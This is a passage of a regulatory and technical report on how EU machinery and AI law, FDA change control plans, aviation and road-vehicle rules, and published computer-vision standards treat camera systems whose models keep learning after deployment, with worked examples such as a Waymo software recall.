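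An official guide to the regulation may settle this in practice, though it will not be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission released the first four chapters of the official guide in autumn 2026, but in October the drafting group had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. Until the official guide is finished, a manufacturer of a locked safety camera who wants to avoid the risk can voluntarily go to a notified body.

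### What a machine may change about itself

The Machinery Regulation defines substantial modification more narrowly than the AI Act does. A change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either added guards or protective devices that entail changes to the safety control system, or further measures for stability or mechanical strength.

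The definition of a substantial modification fits a press with a more powerful motor better than a camera with new weights. A person-detecting camera might miss one entry in 100,000 when it is new and one in 1,000 after a year of learning, a hundredfold increase in risk. But if restoring the old weights solves the problem, the machine needs no new guard or stronger frame, so the change may not count as a substantial modification.

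Other provisions close much of this gap. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III requires the manufacturer to set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. It also forbids the machine or an operator to change settings or rules in any way that could lead to a hazardous situation, and it explicitly includes the learning phase. The regulation can't be meant to ban all self-evolving safety systems, because Annex I provides a procedure for assessing them. But read literally, section 1.2.1 would rule out almost any learning in a person detector, since nearly every update could make it miss someone. The manufacturer presumably has to show that learning stays within limits that keep the machine safe, for example with capped weights or a fixed checker, as described in the previous section.

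In addition, the control system of a self-evolving machine must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine so that it stays safe. A robot may therefore learn a better way to grip a part, as long as it does not reach over the fence to do so.

The holder of a type certificate must also tell the notified body about every modification to the approved type that may affect conformity, and each one needs additional approval. The regulation doesn't address whether learning by an installed camera counts as such a modification. If the notified body approved the update rule and its limits, a camera that learns within those limits arguably still matches the approved type. That argument is much weaker if the manufacturer submitted only the original weights.

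The evidence includes a description of the capabilities and limitations of safety-related systems that rely on sensors, and of their data, development, testing and validation. Authorities can also ask for the source code or programming logic of safety software if they need it to check compliance.

The regulation also requires a self-evolving machine to record data on its software's safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. It doesn't specify which data are enough. Keeping every image from the earlier 25-frame-per-second camera, at 216 GB a day, would take about 79 terabytes. A 100-byte record of each decision would take about 79 gigabytes, but an investigator could not use it to rerun the model. The regulation requires a separate log, kept for five years, of the safety software versions uploaded after the sale. Weights that a camera computes itself may not count as "uploaded", so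 this log might omit the changes that an investigator most needs to trace. Section 1.1.9 may fill this gap because it requires the machine to collect evidence of modifications to its software or configuration, but it doesn't specify how long to keep that evidence.

### How AI Act requirements will reach machinery

Until July 2026, a machine with a high-risk AI system had to comply fully with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's amendment moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act's Annex I, so only a few of the Act's articles now apply to it directly. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on accuracy, feedback loops and technical documentation, as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports.

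Article 43(4), which exempts planned learning, is not on that list. Machinery law will therefore rely on its own rule that a change the manufacturer planned is not a substantial modification, and on the notified body's approval of changes to the type. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* observes that the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes. Self-evolving safety cameras may need a notified body's assessment from January 2027, more than a year before any of the new AI requirements apply.

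### FDA's predetermined change control plans

In the US, a manufacturer must ordinarily make a new submission to FDA before making a major change to a medical device's intended use, or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress gave FDA explicit power to approve changes in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and once FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

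FDA published its final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices on 4 December 2024. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) describes it as largely similar to the April 2023 draft it replaced. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact.

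For example, a manufacturer might have a program that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and was tested on images from two brands of scanner. In the description, the manufacturer might state that it will extend the program to a third brand. The methods section would set out how many images from that brand the manufacturer will collect, who will label them, how it will retrain the model and what sensitivity the new version must reach before release. The impact assessment would weigh the benefit to hospitals with the third brand against the risk that the program performs worse on the first two. If the new version fails the test, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

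FDA's approach is more concrete than the AI Act's provision for "pre-determined" changes, and FDA examines the plan itself. The guidance covers the main routes to the US market: the 510(k) route for devices similar to one already on sale, the De Novo route for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the riskiest devices. The guidance makes recommendations, so a manufacturer may propose another format, but FDA must still authorise the plan.

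In the guidance, FDA also asks manufacturers to state whether software will implement a modification automatically or with human involvement, and whether all devices will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own site or patients. This leaves room for a manufacturer to propose a camera that adapts to its hospital without human approval. The manufacturer would still have to convince FDA with evidence, which is harder when every hospital ends up with a different model.

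In February 2020, before the guidance existed, FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, together with a plan of this kind for later modifications. A device with an authorised plan doesn't necessarily learn by itself. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) suggests that plans may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve over time, but they are just as convenient for a manufacturer with two ordinary releases a year.

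US law also partly guards against small losses in performance that add up. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device because it resembles one with a change plan, FDA compares the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan. This prevents a slow decline from carrying over to the next product. Within a single device, the plan's own release rules have to prevent that decline.

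### One adapting model under three regimes

Two hypothetical vision systems share a design, but one reads chest X-rays in hospitals and the other stops a factory robot when a person comes near. Every night, each installed unit retrains the last layer of its network on images from its own site, then tests the retrained network on a stored set of labelled images. If the network passes, the unit uses it the next morning without anyone at the manufacturer approving the change.

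| | X-ray reader in the EU | Robot camera in the EU | X-ray reader in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules on change | AI Act, alongside medical device law | Machinery Regulation | FDA change control plan |
| Update that needs new approval | One outside the planned changes that affects compliance or purpose | One that may affect the conformity of the approved type | One outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
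| Who examines the plan | Notified body | Notified body | FDA |
| Main evidence | Planned changes, signed test reports, monitoring plan | Risks of the intended evolution, limits on learning, validation | Planned changes, methods, impact assessment |
| Starts to apply | 2 August 2028 for the AI Act | 20 January 2027 | Already applies |

The nightly updates could be lawful in all three places, provided the assessor accepts the update rule and its tests in advance. The strictest condition applies to the robot camera, because the Machinery Regulation prohibits a system from changing itself in ways that could lead to a hazard, even if the manufacturer planned the changes. A manufacturer would probably find it easier to keep the person detector locked and let the system learn only tasks that don't affect safety.

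In the EU, the plan for the X-ray reader has to satisfy both the AI Act and medical device law. The AI Act's exemption only determines whether a change is a substantial modification under that Act. Under medical device law, a change that could affect an approved device's safety or performance may also need the notified body's approval. This overlap may shrink, because the Commission must identify by 2 August 2027 where product laws such as medical device law already give equivalent protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases.

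The regimes also differ when the site changes. Suppose a hospital buys a new brand of scanner and the nightly learning starts to adapt to its images. In the US, the manufacturer must check whether the plan covers that brand and, if it doesn't, whether the change needs a new submission. In the EU, the provider must ask whether it foresaw the change. If the hospital retrained the model on its own initiative, it may have become the provider. In the factory, someone might move the camera to a faster robot that needs an extra guard wired into the safety controls. If the manufacturer didn't plan for that, whoever made the change becomes the manufacturer under the law and must arrange a new conformity assessment for the affected machine.

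## What vehicle and aircraft safety rules say about learning in service

Aviation authorities currently expect a safety-related model to be locked before they approve it. Road-vehicle regulators assume that a car's software will change many times after the sale, and they regulate how the manufacturer prepares and delivers each change. In both sectors, manufacturers can learn from aircraft and vehicles in service, but the rules offer little guidance on camera systems that update their own models.

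### EASA's guidance covers frozen models

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper's examples include a visual landing guidance system and software that finds damage in X-ray and ultrasonic images. It covers offline learning, in which the model is "frozen" at approval, but excludes online learning, which EASA defines as continuously updating the model's parameters from data acquired in operation.

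The guidance would not cover a camera that retrained itself every Sunday, because its model would not be locked, even though it would not update continuously. The guidance probably would not cover a camera that only re-estimates its normalisation statistics either, since its model isn't locked.

EASA also limits what a frozen model may do. Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level according to the harm its failure could cause, from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no safety effect). For aircraft, EASA will initially accept models trained with labels only at level C or below, because experience is limited and some methods of showing compliance at the highest levels don't exist yet. It will initially accept models trained without labels only at level D. Test-time adaptation also works without labels, so EASA would presumably limit it at least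 as strictly if the agency ever allowed online learning.

The paper's approach to estimating risk shows why a frozen model is easier to approve. An applicant can measure a model's error during development and add an allowance for how much worse it may do on new images:

error in operation ≈ error in development + generalisation gap

Suppose a landing camera misplaces the runway in 0.01% of development images, and the applicant calculates that the error rate in service will be at most 0.02 percentage points higher. The safety assessment would then use 0.03%. EASA cautions that such figures are averages, so the error rate could be much higher when the sun is low. If the camera system kept learning, the applicant would need a new estimate for each version or a limit that held for all of them.

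### Monitoring in service

A frozen model can still encounter conditions it wasn't trained for, so EASA expects applicants to plan for drift. Applicants define the conditions the model is designed for, called its operational design domain, and provide a way to detect images from outside it. EASA notes that this is much harder for images than for a few sensor readings. An applicant can check an altitude against a permitted range, but there is no single number to check to tell whether a runway is too unusual for the model.

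Sometimes the definition of the domain is incomplete. For example, an applicant might specify limits on rain, fog and daylight but not consider volcanic ash. An image of a runway covered in ash could then satisfy every written limit and still be unlike anything in the training data. EASA calls this a novelty. After analysing it, the developer can add the missing condition to the definition.

Applicants must also identify which data to record in service, and set metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. For the landing camera, they might expect at most 1% of images each month to fall outside the domain, and investigate if the figure reached 3%. EASA suggests repeating the initial safety analysis with in-service data to see whether the safety margin is shrinking. Applicants therefore use the recorded data to evaluate the model without changing it.

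In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation regulators, EASA (2026) similarly suggests that national authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage data drift and falling performance after deployment. An applicant with a frozen model could answer by describing an alarm and a plan for retraining.

### The 2025 rulemaking proposal

The concept paper is guidance that anticipates future rules. EASA took the first step towards the rules themselves on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to EASA's consultation page, the notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

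EASA told an aviation training magazine that continuous or online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage (Halldale, *Navigating the Runway*). Developers are to train models offline and introduce new versions through controlled, documented changes, and models are monitored in service for falling performance. EASA says this keeps adaptation auditable and lets innovation proceed within manageable safety limits, but it doesn't argue that online learning could never be safe.

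According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on a drone-regulation site, the proposal excludes online learning systems from its scope, along with systems whose failure could be catastrophic. For an applicant, the practical effect is similar to a ban, although the exclusion doesn't prohibit these systems. The maker of a self-learning landing camera would have no standard route to approval and would have to convince EASA that the camera is safe without specifications to meet.

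AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that act with little or no human involvement. Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error, but a developer can run the trials in a simulator and freeze the weights before approval, so accepting it doesn't require accepting online learning.

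### The joint industry standard

The aerospace industry is writing its own standard for developing machine-learning systems. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, has worked on it since 2019. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

The committee excluded online learning early on. The scope note of a preparatory report by EUROCAE (2021) limits both that report and the future standard to offline learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for a meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a first issue of the standard limited to "non-adaptive" models trained with labels. The slides briefly explain that allowing only supervised offline learning limits risk.

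The slides also describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A model that keeps changing doesn't fit either category well, so the committee would need a way to qualify the model's update rule instead.

For aircraft, the draft has the same upper limit as EASA's guidance, level C. But for air traffic systems, it allows software at assurance levels that EASA's concept paper initially rules out (SWAL 2 and AL 3, on two scales where 1 is the most demanding). A developer could therefore follow the draft and still build an air traffic system that EASA isn't ready to accept.

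The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

| Document | Learning covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Frozen models | Published March 2024, not binding |
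| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Comments closed August 2026 |
| EASA proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Offline learning with controlled updates | Comments closed March 2026, responses pending in September |
| ARP6983 / ED-324, first issue | Frozen models trained with labels | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |

### Software updates under UN Regulation No. 156

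In Europe, Japan and many other countries, an authority approves each type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. This is called type approval. Cars used to change little after leaving the factory, but many now receive new software, and UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, adapts type approval to them.

Under the regulation, an authority first audits the manufacturer's software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking and documenting updates, and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It then checks that the vehicle type can receive updates safely. For example, the manufacturer must protect updates against tampering and confirm that each one is compatible with the vehicles that will receive it.

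The manufacturer must assess whether each update affects a system that needed approval. A new radio menu normally doesn't, but a change to the automated lane-keeping software may, and the manufacturer may then need an extension of the existing approval or a new one. An identification number, the RXSWIN, links the software to the approval. The X stands for the relevant UN regulation, so lane-keeping software approved under Regulation No. 157 has an R157SWIN. When a software change leads to an extended or new approval, the manufacturer must change the number. An inspector can read the number from the car and look up which software the car should have.

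This works well when the manufacturer sends the same package to 100,000 cars, but badly if each car learns separately, because all of them could report the same number while each runs a different model. The regulation's definitions don't settle whether such learning counts as an update. They define software as digital data and instructions, which clearly includes a network's weights. But they define a software update as a "package" used to move to a new version, and weights that a car computes for itself don't arrive in a package.

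A manufacturer shouldn't read this as permission for on-board learning. If learning changed how an approved lane-keeping system performed, the car might no longer match its approved type, whether or not the change counted as an update. The manufacturer would also struggle to assess the change beforehand, as required, because nobody would know the new weights yet.

The regulation also requires a car to restore the previous software or enter a safe state if an update fails or is interrupted. This requirement does not cover a badly trained model that installs correctly, so the manufacturer still needs the kind of rollback described earlier.

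### Voluntary standards for road vehicles

ISO 24089, published in 2023, sets engineering requirements for these updates. They cover the organisation, the vehicle, its update infrastructure, each update package and the campaign that delivers it. A manufacturer can use the standard to build the management system that Regulation No. 156 requires. The standard covers how to deliver a change safely, so following it doesn't show that a new pedestrian detector is better than the old one.

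ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the AI itself. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less agreement than a full ISO standard. It builds on two older standards for cars, one on faults in electronic systems and one on systems that work as designed but perform inadequately. A camera that fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume falls under the second, because nothing in it has broken. The specification calls for developers to argue from evidence that the AI is safe enough, and to re-evaluate that argument during operation.

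UL 4600 is a US standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020. Under it, the developer writes a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, and supports each claim with evidence. The developer then monitors safety performance indicators, which show whether the claims still hold on the road.

Suppose a safety case claims that a car loses track of a visible pedestrian for over a second at most once every million kilometres. If the fleet's records show that this happens once every 200,000 kilometres, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt. The developer has to correct the system or the safety case.

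In principle, a safety case can cover a learning model more easily than a fixed version number can, because it could include claims about the update rule, the release test and the limits on each change. As with release tests, it is difficult to collect enough evidence about the update rule.

### Rules for automated driving

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, already requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents in service, deal with any safety gaps they find and update the vehicles. The UN's new regulation on automated driving systems, whose text the responsible working party agreed in January 2026, extends this approach beyond lane keeping. It requires manufacturers to run an audited safety management system, present a safety case, monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events to the authorities.

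Under these duties, manufacturers almost have to learn from their fleets, though the cars themselves don't have to learn. A manufacturer can't close a safety gap without finding out what went wrong and changing something.

### How a fleet supplies training data

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described the company's version of this process at a computer vision conference in 2021. He explained how Tesla had trained a network to judge the distance and speed of other vehicles from cameras alone.

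The team started by running a first version of the network in shadow mode in customers' cars. The team also wrote 221 triggers, which made a car save a clip when something looked suspicious, such as when the cameras and the radar disagreed or an object flickered in and out of detection. The cars sent the clips to Tesla, where software labelled them and people checked the labels. Unlike the network in the car, the labelling software could use later frames to work out what an earlier one showed. If a blurred shape turned out to be a lorry two seconds later, the software could label it as a lorry from the start.

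Tesla then retrained the network and sent it back to the cars in shadow mode to look for new failures. It did this seven times before release and ended up with about a million ten-second clips.

This is learning from deployment, because the training data come from cars in use. It is not post-deployment learning in the sense used here, because each car runs a locked model until the company replaces it. The cars select the clips automatically. They would be learning autonomously if they also retrained on those clips and used the retrained model without anyone's approval.

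Central retraining avoids some of the failures of self-updating cameras. A wrong prediction becomes a training label only if it gets past the labelling software and the people who check it, and the company can test one candidate model instead of a million. But the triggers can miss errors, as the factory's inspectors did when they looked only at rejected parts. If the cameras misread an object with high confidence, the radar data matches and the driver doesn't react, the triggers may not fire, and then the clip never reaches the training set.

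### A recall in Phoenix

The process is also slower than learning on board, as a recall by the driverless taxi company Waymo shows. On 11 December 2023, one of its cars in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle across a turning lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had a passenger, nobody was hurt and the damage was minor.

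Waymo said the software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup wasn't facing the direction in which the tow truck was pulling it. The company developed and tested a correction, then installed it across the fleet between 20 December and 12 January. When it filed a recall in February 2024 covering the software in 444 vehicles, all of them already had the correction.

In the two collisions, cars with the same software made the same mistake. The corrected software first reached the fleet nine days after the crashes, and the last cars received it after 32 days. A car that learned by itself might have adjusted within seconds of the first collision, but that would have helped the second car only if the two had shared the update within minutes, before anyone could have tested it.

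## What published computer-vision and AI standards contain

As of December 2026, no published standard appears to be specifically about vision systems that learn in use. Several general AI standards deal with models that change after deployment, but they are not specific to vision and apply equally to a loan-approval program. The standards written for computer vision mostly cover how to measure accuracy, connect software or deliver models.

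In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. A standard can therefore describe a precaution at length without requiring anyone to take it.

### Testing a model after deployment

ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), describes the processes for building, running and retiring an AI system. It lists "measurable potential decay" among the differences between AI and traditional software. The desired behaviour may change after a model has been trained to imitate it, so monitoring for drift "can be required".

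The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 includes "continuous validation", or testing after deployment, in its example life cycle, but only for continuous learning. ISO/IEC 5338 also applies it to locked models, which don't learn after deployment, because they too can suffer from drift and technical faults.

ISO/IEC 5338 describes training a model, testing it, deploying it and then validating it continuously. Organisations may repeat stages or run them in parallel, but the standard recommends building a function before verifying and deploying it. A camera can follow this order if it updates once a week, but not if it updates after every frame.

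A maker who claims conformity must carry out every process in the standard or document why one is not relevant. The maker of a self-learning camera could hardly argue that testing after deployment is irrelevant. But the standard leaves much of the detail to the contract. It recommends that suppliers negotiating with a customer consider monitoring or intervention during operation, in case performance varies with the incoming data.

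ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), technical specification 42119-2, applies existing software-testing standards to AI. Testers identify risks, rate each one by likelihood and severity, and choose tests to match. One example that suits a self-learning camera is continuous testing for systems "that can change behaviour in production", but the specification also allows testers to choose other treatments, including accepting the risk. A camera maker that judged collapse too unlikely to test for could therefore still claim to follow the specification.

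The specification also describes periodically repeating the initial model tests as essential. If the model is locked, the same images will give the same score, so testers need newer images to detect drift. If the model keeps learning, the old images are also useful because they can reveal forgetting.

The specification refers testers to checklists of quality characteristics to help them identify risks, including those in ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems. One characteristic is "functional adaptability", which is roughly how accurately a system can take in information from data and use it in later predictions. Buyers can use this term for the ability to learn, but they would still have to state how quickly a camera must adapt to fog and how much of its clear-weather accuracy it may lose.

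### Two definitions of concept drift

ISO/IEC 5338 and ISO/IEC 42119-2 define "concept drift" differently. In 5338, concept drift is a change in the desired output, and a change in the incoming data is called data drift. In 42119-2, concept drift is a change in the statistical properties of the input data that lowers the model's performance. The table applies both definitions literally to an inspection camera.

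| What changes | ISO/IEC 5338 | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 |
|---|---|---|
| A new lens blurs the images and accuracy falls | Data drift | Concept drift |
| A new lens blurs the images but accuracy stays the same | Data drift | Not concept drift |
| The plant starts to accept short scratches and the images stay the same | Concept drift | Not concept drift |

If a contract requires a maker to "monitor for concept drift" without citing a definition, the maker could test only for changes in the images. If the plant then began to accept parts with short scratches, the camera would keep rejecting them, and the maker could still claim to have met the contract.

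### Accuracy at one point in time

The draft European standard prEN 18281, *Artificial Intelligence*, sets out methods for evaluating vision systems. CEN released it for comment in March 2026, and a standards catalogue lists its publication date as March 2027. The European Commission requested the standard and the catalogue links it to the AI Act, so it could become one of the harmonised standards that add detail to the Act's general accuracy requirement.

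The draft defines about 40 measures and matches them to tasks. Users must calculate every numerical measure reproducibly and guard against errors such as division by zero. Where some classes are much rarer than others, they must also correct measures that are sensitive to this imbalance. One way is to use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy in each class.

Balanced accuracy here is the average of the shares of good and cracked parts that a system classifies correctly. For the inspection system described earlier, it fell from (98.0 + 95)/2 = 96.5% to (99.0 + 20)/2 = 59.5% over the month of learning because the system missed far more cracks, even though its overall accuracy rose.

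Someone has to repeat the test after that month, though. The draft describes its accuracy metrics as "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions" that can't guarantee stable performance on their own. For broader assessments of robustness, it refers to a separate document, prEN 18229-2. One of the metrics, IDF1, measures how consistently a system tracks the same object through a video. The draft describes it as poorly suited to continuous evaluation because users calculate it over a whole sequence, so it could not serve as a live alarm for a roadside camera.

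Another measure in the draft, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), could help to detect drift. A pretrained network converts each image into a list of features, and the FID compares the features of two sets of images:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean features of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, which record how the features vary together, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. For a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². In the earlier fog example, a channel's mean fell from 10 to 6 and its standard deviation from 4 to 2, which gives 16 + 4 = 20.

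People often use the FID to judge generated pictures, but the draft notes that it can also compare training images with images from operation. This requires no labels. A higher score means a bigger difference, but the definition gives no score at which to raise an alarm. Like other drift tests based on images, the FID can't detect a change in the rule about scratches.

A companion draft with the same main title, CEN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026, prEN 18288), classifies vision tasks by their goal, such as locating an object or labelling every pixel. The classification doesn't distinguish locked models from adaptive ones, because a camera that detects pedestrians performs the same task with either. A buyer could still use it to state what an update must not damage. The draft splits object detection into finding the object and classifying it, and an error in either can spoil the result.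 After an update, a system might label every crack correctly but place the boxes slightly too far to the left, so that a machine cuts out the wrong piece of metal.

The draft also states that context affects how difficult a task is, using the example of a car that has to detect pedestrians at night, in heavy rain and at high speed. A release test done only in daylight would provide little evidence of how the system performs in such conditions.

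### Pass marks and attacks

Buyers need to know what score is good enough as well as what to measure. In December 2025, IEEE, an international engineering association, approved a project to develop the *Standard for Binary Compliance Requirements of Industrial Vision Inspection Systems* (P3796). The standard would be a yes-or-no checklist for cameras that inspect household appliances during manufacture, with thresholds for measures such as the share of good parts wrongly rejected and the share of defective parts wrongly accepted.

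This would make the rules easy to apply, but passing the checklist once would reveal little about a model that keeps changing. The camera described earlier, which trained on its own answers, could have passed on its first day and become useless soon afterwards. P3796's scope does not mention learning or updates, although the working group could still add a question about whether the model is locked.

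IEEE standard 2671 (IEEE, 2022) covers data formats, data transmission and performance metrics for "online detection" in factories. "Online" here appears to mean inspection during production rather than online learning. IEEE standard 3110 (IEEE, 2025) covers the programming interfaces that connect vision algorithms to learning software and data sets during development. Neither standard's scope mentions changes to a model after installation.

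IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Vulnerability Test for Machine Learning Models* (P3157) comes closer to addressing poisoning. Its scope includes vulnerabilities in vision models and in "their training processes", how to choose tests, and how to decide when testing is complete. A tester could reasonably include the backdoor attack described earlier when testing a face reader that updates its own templates. IEEE approved the project in March 2022 and still lists it as unfinished. Because it is a recommended practice, its advice to testers will not be binding.

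### Delivering models to cameras

IEEE 3161 is the vision standard that comes closest to describing a system that changes while in use. It sets out an architecture, called a "digital retina", for city camera networks. According to the IEEE Computer Society, each camera usually sends out one stream of video, but a digital retina has three streams: compressed video for people to watch, compact numerical features for machines to analyse, and a model stream that incrementally updates the deep learning models.

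In *IEEE Std 3161TM-2022*, Wang, Zhu and Ji (2025) list "model-updatability" among the technical characteristics of the standard's architecture. They report that industries including transport and public safety already use systems based on the standard. A companion standard, published in February 2024, defines the protocols for sending videos, features, models and control information between cameras, local servers and the cloud.

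The model stream suits central retraining, but it could also deliver weights that a computer had retrained and sent out without anyone's approval. Wang and colleagues describe no test that a model must pass before it enters the stream. By June 2025, their working group had standardised how to deliver a model but was only starting on the parts that cover test specifications and evaluation.

Another IEEE standard, 2941, covers the representation, compression, distribution and management of AI models. The IEEE Computer Society lists secure and credible distribution among the needs it meets. Secure distribution protects cameras against forged updates but not against badly trained ones.

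In January 2025, ITU-T, the telecommunication standards arm of the United Nations agency ITU, moved two documents into its approval procedure (ITU-T, 2025). F.748.48 is a technical specification for deploying models from an AI cloud platform, and F.743.29 covers "model generalization" in video surveillance. Generalisation means working well on scenes that were not in the training data. A maker can pursue it by training on more varied images before release or by adapting the model at each site, so the term doesn't necessarily mean that the model learns after deployment. Two other ITU-T documents cover training, F.743.22 for surveillance algorithms and F.748.82 for robustness.

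### A Chinese draft for vision platforms

China's group standards are voluntary documents issued by associations. One consultation draft, 中国联合国采购促进会's *计算机视觉开发推理系统技术规范* (2025), deals directly with updating vision models. It is a technical specification for systems that develop and run these models, and its issuing body promotes Chinese participation in UN procurement. According to the drafting notes, 中国联合国采购促进会's *《计算机视觉开发推理系统技术规范》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025), a company in Shandong proposed the standard, and a drafting group formed in December 2024 and completed the draft the following month. The notes attribute uneven quality and poor compatibility to the lack of common rules.

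The draft covers platforms where staff label images, train models and deploy them to servers or local devices. It isn't aimed at cameras that retrain themselves, but these platforms need many of the same controls, because a badly trained model can cause harm whether a person or a camera started its training.

It contains plenty of precise figures, most of them for ordinary software performance.

| Subject | What the draft requires |
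|---|---|
| Registered users | At least 100 |
| Storage for images and video | At least 4 terabytes |
| Opening the home page | Under 3 seconds, or 5 at busy times |
| Loading a model | At most 30 seconds |
| Recovering from an ordinary fault | Within 6 hours |
| Accuracy of an updated model | No minimum |
| Monitoring for drift | Not required |
| Returning to an earlier model | Not required |

The most relevant clause requires the platform to start tests automatically, including unit, integration and performance tests, whenever someone submits code or updates a model. The platform then quickly deploys whatever has passed. The draft defines unit tests as checks on small pieces of software and integration tests as checks on whether components work together. Performance tests measure response time and throughput under different loads. A new model that missed every crack could therefore pass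 all three if it ran quickly and returned its answers in the right format.

The platform must also provide tools that show a model's accuracy and recall (the share of real defects it finds) during training, and it must support a full evaluation afterwards. An engineer could use these tools to stop a bad update, but the draft sets no minimum score and does not require comparing the new model with the one in use. The operator decides whether to accept the update.

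After deployment, the platform monitors processor load, memory use and network traffic, and alerts an administrator to faults. None of these figures would show that a model had started to label every part as good, because such a model uses about as much computing power as a working one.

The draft requires version records for data sets and version control for code, but not for trained models. It also requires regular backups of system data and recommends storing model parameters in a database, so an administrator could probably recover an old model. This falls short of the planned rollback described earlier, because the draft doesn't specify what should trigger a rollback or what to restore along with the model.

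The six-hour limit for ordinary faults would also give little protection. At the earlier example's rate of five parts a second, a bad model can inspect 108,000 parts in six hours. The number could be much higher, because recovery starts only after someone notices that the model has failed.

The draft allows a deep learning model to label training images, alone or with people. It requires tools for checking and reviewing labels when several people work together, but sets no limit on the share of labels the model may produce. The platform could therefore train a new model on an old one's mistakes, even though staff manage every step.

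### Projects that come close

In May 2026, ITU-T's working party on media and AI applications started 13 projects, but none has a title about vision systems that keep learning after deployment (ITU-T, 2026). The vision projects include test methods for event-based cameras (which record changes in brightness instead of full frames), a service that looks for anomalies in wind farms, and the diagnosis of electrical faults from infrared images.

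The most relevant project is F.AICP-MIR, on "model iteration requirements" for AI cloud platforms. Model iteration normally means producing a series of improved versions, so the project may prove useful for central retraining and release tests. It is not specific to vision, and it concerns cloud platforms rather than cameras that update their own weights.

Another of the 13, ITU-T's *Requirements and architecture for visual-guided robotic skill acquisition system*, is due in the second quarter of 2028 and concerns robots that learn skills with the help of vision. However, a robot can learn to grip a new part while the model that interprets its camera images stays locked.

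Some Chinese documents also have promising titles. *人工智能驱动的工业视觉检测系统通用技术要求* (2025), from 广西电子商务企业联合会, a federation of e-commerce companies in Guangxi, covers general technical requirements for AI-driven industrial inspection. *视频图像感知智能应用适配技术要求*, a draft Beijing standard from 北京市市场监督管理局, concerns the "adaptation" (适配) of intelligent applications for video and image sensing, but 适配 usually means making software compatible with a device or platform, not letting a model learn. Chinese associations issue so many group standards that a little-known one on self-learning vision could exist.

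### Gaps named in the 2025 review

*State of play and future directions in industrial computer vision AI standards* (Stefanidou, Radoglou-Grammatikis and colleagues, 2025) examined 21 documents on computer vision, some of them still drafts, and sorted them into six topics. A document could fall under several topics. Fourteen dealt with accuracy, performance and processing, and eight with security, robustness and risk. Only three dealt with data management and quality. Learning after deployment was not one of the topics.

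In its discussion of risk, the review criticises the "build-then-test" approach to AI development for often neglecting the long-term risks of fine-tuning and adaptation after deployment. It calls for risk assessment throughout a system's life, with human oversight and real-time monitoring. It does not propose specific clauses or test methods, and its table leaves out general AI standards such as ISO/IEC 5338, which already includes testing after deployment.

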